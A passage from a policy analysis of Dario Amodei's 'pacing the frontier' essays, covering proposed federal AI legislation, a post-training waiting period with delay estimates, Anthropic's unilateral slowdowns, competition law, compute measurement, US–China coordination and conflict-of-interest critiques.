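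The accord probably does not bring Anthropic's matching commitments into force, even though it covers most of Anthropic's strongest competitors. The promise to match competitors applies only if there is strong evidence that every relevant competitor can make a strong safety argument. The signatories have agreed to use certain procedures, but a company could follow all four layers and still find that it cannot make such an argument.

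A signature is also weak evidence that a company has followed the procedures. Completed audits would be much better evidence, especially if the auditors reported on each company separately and shared the results with its rivals. Even then, Anthropic could be released from its promise if a relevant competitor outside the accord, such as DeepSeek or Alibaba, lacked a strong safety argument.

### Five principles for legislation

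Amodei's second essay, published on 30 November, relies less on agreement between companies and more on law. He proposes five principles for federal legislation, and Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, quotes much of the detail:

1. **Risk assessments.** Developers would assess alignment, monitoring and security risks whenever they begin training a new frontier model or using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
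2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies, or outside organisations they license, would test frontier models.
3. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier developer would have to admit them.
4. **A speed limit.** After building a much more capable model, a developer would have to wait before using it to improve later ones.
5. **Pacing the frontier.** The growth of capabilities would have to leave time for safety and security to keep up.

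Amodei also wants the government to be able to block a model's release, or its training and internal use, if the risk to the public is unacceptable. Puel (2026) explains in *Dario Amodei appelle de nouveau à ralentir le développement de l'IA* that Amodei is asking Congress to impose the same kind of brake on all his competitors.

If Congress passed such a law, American rivals would have to adopt comparable safeguards. Anthropic would no longer need to assume that they would do so voluntarily, but it would depend even more on governments acting in time.

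There may be little time for a policy solution. Hashim and colleagues report that some people expect full recursive self-improvement, in which AI can train a stronger successor by itself, as soon as next summer. California's SB 53 took a year from introduction to taking effect. But a federal bill is available, Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, which would set a federal minimum standard. She released an updated version in November with a new category for catastrophic risk from recursive self-improvement. Hashim and colleagues think it is premature to give up on policy.

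The executive branch can move faster than Congress. Parekh recalls that in June the US government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days and then restricted access to OpenAI's. But a temporary intervention does not give developers a stable rule to plan around.

Amodei also wants to keep existing liability law, so that following the new rules would not protect a company from being sued for carelessness. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, strongly agrees. Liability has the advantage that it already applies to rivals without a new law from Congress, but both men think it is not enough by itself.

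### How the speed limit would work

Amodei suggests an initial waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could lengthen. During that time, the developer could not use its new model to improve the capabilities of future frontier models. Its researchers would presumably keep using the previous model.

The resulting delay depends on how much faster research goes with the new model. Suppose the wait is *w* days and research goes *k* times as fast with the new model as with the old one. The work done during the wait would have taken only *w*/*k* days with the new model, so the next model arrives later by:

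delay = *w* − *w*/*k* = *w* × (1 − 1/*k*)

This assumes that the next model takes longer than the waiting period to build.

| Research speed with the new model | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 times the old speed | 3 days | 12 days | 18 days |
| 2 times | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |
| 5 times | 11 days | 48 days | 72 days |

Developers lose little by waiting while new models add little to research, but this loss grows as the models become more useful. The waiting period also limits how often AI can improve itself. With a 90-day wait, a developer could use each new model to help build the next only about four times a year.

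Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, used a much more detailed model to estimate that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. Both figures are medians with wide uncertainty. He assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement, which he calls generous. Lifland supports the idea but wants a longer wait.

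### What Anthropic has done alone

Anthropic is trying a 14-day version of the waiting period, which it may lengthen over time. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026), the company has also delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model and postponed its next model's pre-training (the first and largest stage of training) from November to January. These steps add to its embedded evaluators and its pause in general releases.

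Unlike the matching commitments, none of the steps has a stated condition about rivals. Amodei says Anthropic will extend the pre-training delay if its own progress on safety and security is not good enough by January. But Anthropic has adopted the waiting period only as an experiment, and the steps do not oblige it to continue if a competitor gets too close.

Competition may still have influenced how far Anthropic went. The Straits Times suggests that the gap between 14 days and the recommended 60 to 90 reflects the pressure on AI companies to keep up with competitors. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei as calling six weeks "very substantial" when leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead, a six-week delay could use up nearly half its lead.

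Lifland estimates that the same delay postpones dangerous capabilities by much less, a median of two to three days, because Anthropic's research continues in the meantime. He thinks this is a slight underestimate. If Anthropic kept up the 14-day wait as AI took over research, the wait would delay Lifland's two milestones by about two and four weeks, respectively.

Those estimates leave out what Anthropic did with the time. It moved staff to security and monitoring, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. The benefit may therefore be greater than a delay of a few days suggests, though the number of issues does not measure how serious they were.

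### Competition law

Competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to limit what they produce, because such agreements usually lead to higher prices or worse products. An agreement among AI companies to train less capable models, or release them later, could look like a cartel even if everyone involved was worried about safety. Amodei acknowledges that some of the most useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support.

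The difficulty depends on the kind of agreement. Companies could probably defend a common test for dangerous abilities more easily than a common limit on progress. Anthropic's waiting period has the advantage of requiring no agreement, because the company slows down alone. The matching commitments may also be safer than a negotiated deal, since Anthropic decides for itself how to respond to competitors' actions.

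Governments could solve the problem by exempting a pacing agreement from competition law or by imposing the limit themselves. Either way, Amodei's second step depends on governments almost as much as his third.

### Measuring progress

A speed limit also needs a way to measure speed. Training compute, the number of operations used to train a model, is fairly easy to define, but Jared Kaplan's December paper on measuring model capabilities gives reasons to doubt that it measures speed well. Kaplan found that better algorithms had contributed more than additional compute to recent growth in capabilities. If algorithmic efficiency triples in a year, as in Anthropic's example, effective compute would triple even under a rule that froze training compute.

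Amodei's waiting period avoids this problem by applying to models with "significantly greater capabilities", but someone has to decide what counts as significant. A developer could make ten improvements of 7 percent each, none significant on its own, and end up with a model about twice as good by the same measure.

Lifland prefers to cap the compute that companies use for AI research. Amodei puts more hope in blocking models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. Kaplan's paper gives some support to Lifland's approach, since Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. An inspector might find it easier to count the chips assigned to research than to judge a safety argument, though the company would also have to show that it was not using its other chips for research.

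### Coordination with China

Amodei wants the United States to seek agreement with China on AI safety while keeping its controls on chip exports. His main method of verification, giving evaluators employee-like access to AI companies, would be hard to extend to China. China would have to give foreign or jointly trusted evaluators that access to its leading companies, and the United States might have to do the same.

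How much this matters depends on how long the slowdown must last. Lifland thinks making the risk very small will take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, so an international agreement is probably necessary. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate. Amodei seems to believe domestic measures can achieve much more, and he may be right if one or two extra years of safety work are enough.

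*Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) argues that the United States has enough of a lead to slow down because it has about nine times as much AI compute as China. Parrack considers the objection that China might pool its compute while American companies cannot. Even if five American companies split the US total equally, each would have 1.8 times as much as all of China. But the lead depends on export controls continuing to work, and it does not give the United States a way to check whether China is following an agreement.

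Diplomacy has produced only early results. The White House has taken steps to set up an incident reporting hotline with China, which Amodei welcomes. The UK Prime Minister's Office announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) that Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

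### Whether the leader should design the slowdown

Anthropic could gain from the rules it proposes. If it is three months ahead and a law delays every company's next model by two months, it is still three months ahead. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that when Amodei asked everyone to slow down, Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. He thinks the AI industry cannot restrain itself because its moral concerns and financial interests do not align.

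Stokel-Walker (2026), in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, raises the related concern that large American companies are warning of danger just as cheaper Chinese open-weight models erode their commercial advantage. Strict rules on such models could protect both the public and the companies' profits.

Anthropic's best reply is that it has also accepted delays that its rivals have not. Such a delay reduces Anthropic's lead, so a plan to protect that lead would be unlikely to start with one. The waiting period might also help rivals even if it applied to everyone, because a company with a weaker model could keep using it to catch up while the leader waited to use its new one.

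Amodei also defends being in front more broadly, because he believes a leading company can draw others towards safer practices. He describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they rejected which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them, and says other companies then become much more interested in those practices. But he admits that being ahead speeds up the whole field, and that a company can have some of this influence without leading. Mowshowitz doubts that the influence justifies speeding up the field, because he thinks even Anthropic's standards are far from adequate.

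Karpf's objection is stronger against industry self-regulation than against pacing itself, since he agrees that commercial competition makes serious harm from AI more likely. Amodei would let a qualified government agency lengthen the waiting period, so the decision would not be Anthropic's alone. An agency could also choose rules that reduce Anthropic's lead, and the company's response to those rules would be a better test of its motives than its support for a rule it wrote itself.
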